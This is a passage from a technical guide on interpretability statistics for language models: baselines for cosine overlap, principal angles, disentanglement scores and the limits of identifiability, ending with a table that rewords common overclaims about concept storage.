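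The overlap between the two directions is also tiny. The squared cosine is 0.0025, so only 0.25 percent of the squared length of one direction lies along the other. If an activation contains the second concept at strength 1, removing the first direction lowers the second concept's reading to 0.9975.

The result isn't even statistically significant if someone picked this pair after checking many others. A set of 1,000 random directions has about 500,000 pairs, and around 700 of them would have an absolute cosine above 0.05. The largest would typically be about 0.075.

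Random directions are also a poor baseline for directions learned from real activations, which vary much more along some axes than others. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal axis, and define the effective number of dimensions as

n = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here n is the participation ratio applied to the variances. If vectors are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and these variances, the cosine between two independent ones has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√n. Difference-in-means directions for meaningless labels behave much like such vectors. If n is 100, the standard deviation is 0.1, so a cosine of 0.05 is ordinary.

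A component that all activations share can have an even larger effect. If two vectors both have the value 1,000 on an outlier coordinate and unrelated values of 1 or −1 on the other 4,095, their cosine similarity is about 0.996. Subtracting the average activation removes this false similarity if the outlier is constant across activations.

A better null distribution comes from other pairs of subjects in the same model. To test whether biology and chemistry overlap unusually, a researcher could take several hundred such pairs, with similar numbers of examples and similar styles of text, and find their directions in the same way at the same layer. The researcher would then report where the cosine for biology and chemistry falls among the others. Shuffling the labels instead estimates how large the cosine would be if neither direction represented a concept.

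The same idea applies to interventions. Grant and colleagues compared the distance between normal and patched activations with the distance between different normal activations. Without that comparison, a nonzero distance could reflect ordinary variation.

### Comparing subspaces

When a concept has several directions, principal angles can compare its whole subspace with another, which a single cosine cannot do. If the columns of a matrix A are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of B do the same for the other, then the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. The largest singular value is the highest cosine between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the highest cosine among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on.

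The principal angles between two subspaces don't depend on which directions represent each subspace, or on a rotation of the whole stream, but they still need to be compared with the angles between random subspaces. For two random 70-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream, the average squared cosine is 70/4,096, or 1.7 percent, but the cosine for the closest pair of directions is about 0.26. These subspaces are about as large as the one that carried a factual relation in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Someone who reported only the closest pair could easily mistake its cosine for a meaningful overlap.

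Whatever two subspaces represent, they must intersect if their dimensions add up to more than the stream's. In this 4,096-dimensional stream, two 2,100-dimensional subspaces share at least 104 dimensions. Principal angles also give every direction in a subspace equal weight, even if nearly all of a concept's variation lies along one direction. A report should therefore state each subspace's size and how much of the variation it captures.

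### Disentanglement scores

Research on disentangled representations, in which separate coordinates represent separate factors such as an object's color and shape, has produced more general scores. The DCI framework measures disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To use it on latents, researchers train classifiers to predict each concept and record how important each latent is to each prediction. They then calculate:

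Disentanglement of a latent = 1 − H(its importance across concepts)

Completeness of a concept = 1 − H(its importance across latents)

H is entropy, scaled to run from 0 when one item has all the importance to 1 when every item has an equal share. Low disentanglement means concepts share a latent, and low completeness means a concept is spread over many latents. Informativeness measures how accurately the classifiers predict the concepts. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) added the size of the representation and its explicitness, which is higher when simpler classifiers are enough. Explicitness helps with the problem that injectivity raises because it measures how easy the information is to use, not just whether it is present.

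*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) applied these scores to sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using artificial sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Disentanglement was high and completeness was low. Most latents indicated only one of the four concepts, but predicting a concept well generally took about ten latents. Changing the top latent for one concept often affected others, so the high disentanglement score didn't mean that the researchers could change the concepts independently. The score also covers only the four labeled concepts, so a latent could score perfectly while responding to many unlabeled ones.

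Completeness depends on the size of the dictionary, so the number of latents a concept's importance is spread over is worth reporting as well. If the importance is spread evenly over 40 latents, completeness is 0.44 in a dictionary of 768 latents and 0.62 in one of 16,384.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on artificial representations for which they knew the right answer. The disentanglement score was perfect even when a representation had lost nine of ten factors. The mean correlation coefficient matches each factor with a coordinate and averages the correlations. It reached as high as 0.97 for a representation that mixed its factors, because the factors were correlated with each other.

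Chance can inflate this coefficient too. For a random representation with m coordinates and n examples, it scales roughly as √(2 ln m / n). With 16,384 coordinates, this expression equals 0.44 for 100 examples and 0.044 for 10,000. Joshi and colleagues therefore include a random representation as a control.

Another difficulty is that some facts determine others. Joshi and colleagues give the example of voltage, which equals current times resistance. Similarly, a country determines its continent, so a latent for France also predicts Europe. Scores that treat country and continent as independent may show entanglement that comes from geography rather than the model.

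Some measures assume that variables are separate. One is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which a model gives the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that this measure assumes different variables in the algorithm correspond to separate activations. A high score can support the algorithm as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the variables are separate.

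### Why finding the right axes takes assumptions

Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that unlabeled data alone can't determine which factors a representation should separate. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, then so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A representation that separates one pair mixes the other, and more data can't determine which pair to separate because either could have generated the same observations.

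The theorem covers any independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, as long as the process that turns them into data can be arbitrary. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem doesn't account for the structure in real data, and that this structure may favor one solution in practice.

Sparse autoencoders rely on this kind of extra structure. They assume that features add up linearly and that few are active at once. If z₁ and z₂ are usually zero and rarely active together, most data points lie along two lines, and axes along those lines describe the data more sparsely than axes at 45 degrees to them. But the same assumption can produce the wrong features, as when the latent for a specific word absorbs a more general one. So unless other evidence shows that the model uses the features, "the SAE found the model's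 features" should become "this SAE found these features by looking for sparse, linear ones".

### Eight claims and how to fix them

In this table, the figures for the forty latents, the decoded capital and the overlapping features are invented. The others come from experiments described in this or earlier sections.

| Claim | Fault | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about Barack Obama is in one neuron. | Influence is not sole storage. | In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying one neuron's activation by −3 cut a measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123. Other neurons may write along the same direction. |
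| Gender is one direction. | One direction is always enough to erase a binary label linearly. | In a set of GloVe word vectors, removing the difference in class averages hid gender from linear probes. INLP took 35 rounds on similar data. |
| The concept is spread over forty latents. | The count depends on the dictionary, and the concept may still have one direction. | With this SAE, a probe needs 40 latents to match a linear probe on the raw activations. With another random seed, it needs 31. |
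| Biology and the model's other knowledge are inseparable. | The claim generalizes from the failure of particular methods on one model. | At the same level of forgetting, weighted gradient ascent did about four times as much damage to other knowledge in an ordinary 254-million-parameter model as in the most separated versions. Each version was trained once. |
| The capital is stored in layer 10, because a probe can decode it. | Decoding shows neither storage nor use. | A linear probe reads the capital from layer 10 for 80 percent of held-out countries, compared with 5 percent in an untrained model. |
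| The French and Arabic features overlap. | Almost all directions overlap. | Their cosine is 0.05, at the 55th percentile for pairs of language features in this layer. |
| Language models store facts in their middle MLPs. | The claim goes from activations in one model to storage in all models. | In GPT-2 XL, noise on the subject lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points. |
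| GPT-2 small represents the order of names along this MLP direction. | The patch may activate a pathway that is normally dormant. | Patching along the direction lowered the preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but only by 13.5 percent without the part that can't affect the MLP's output. |
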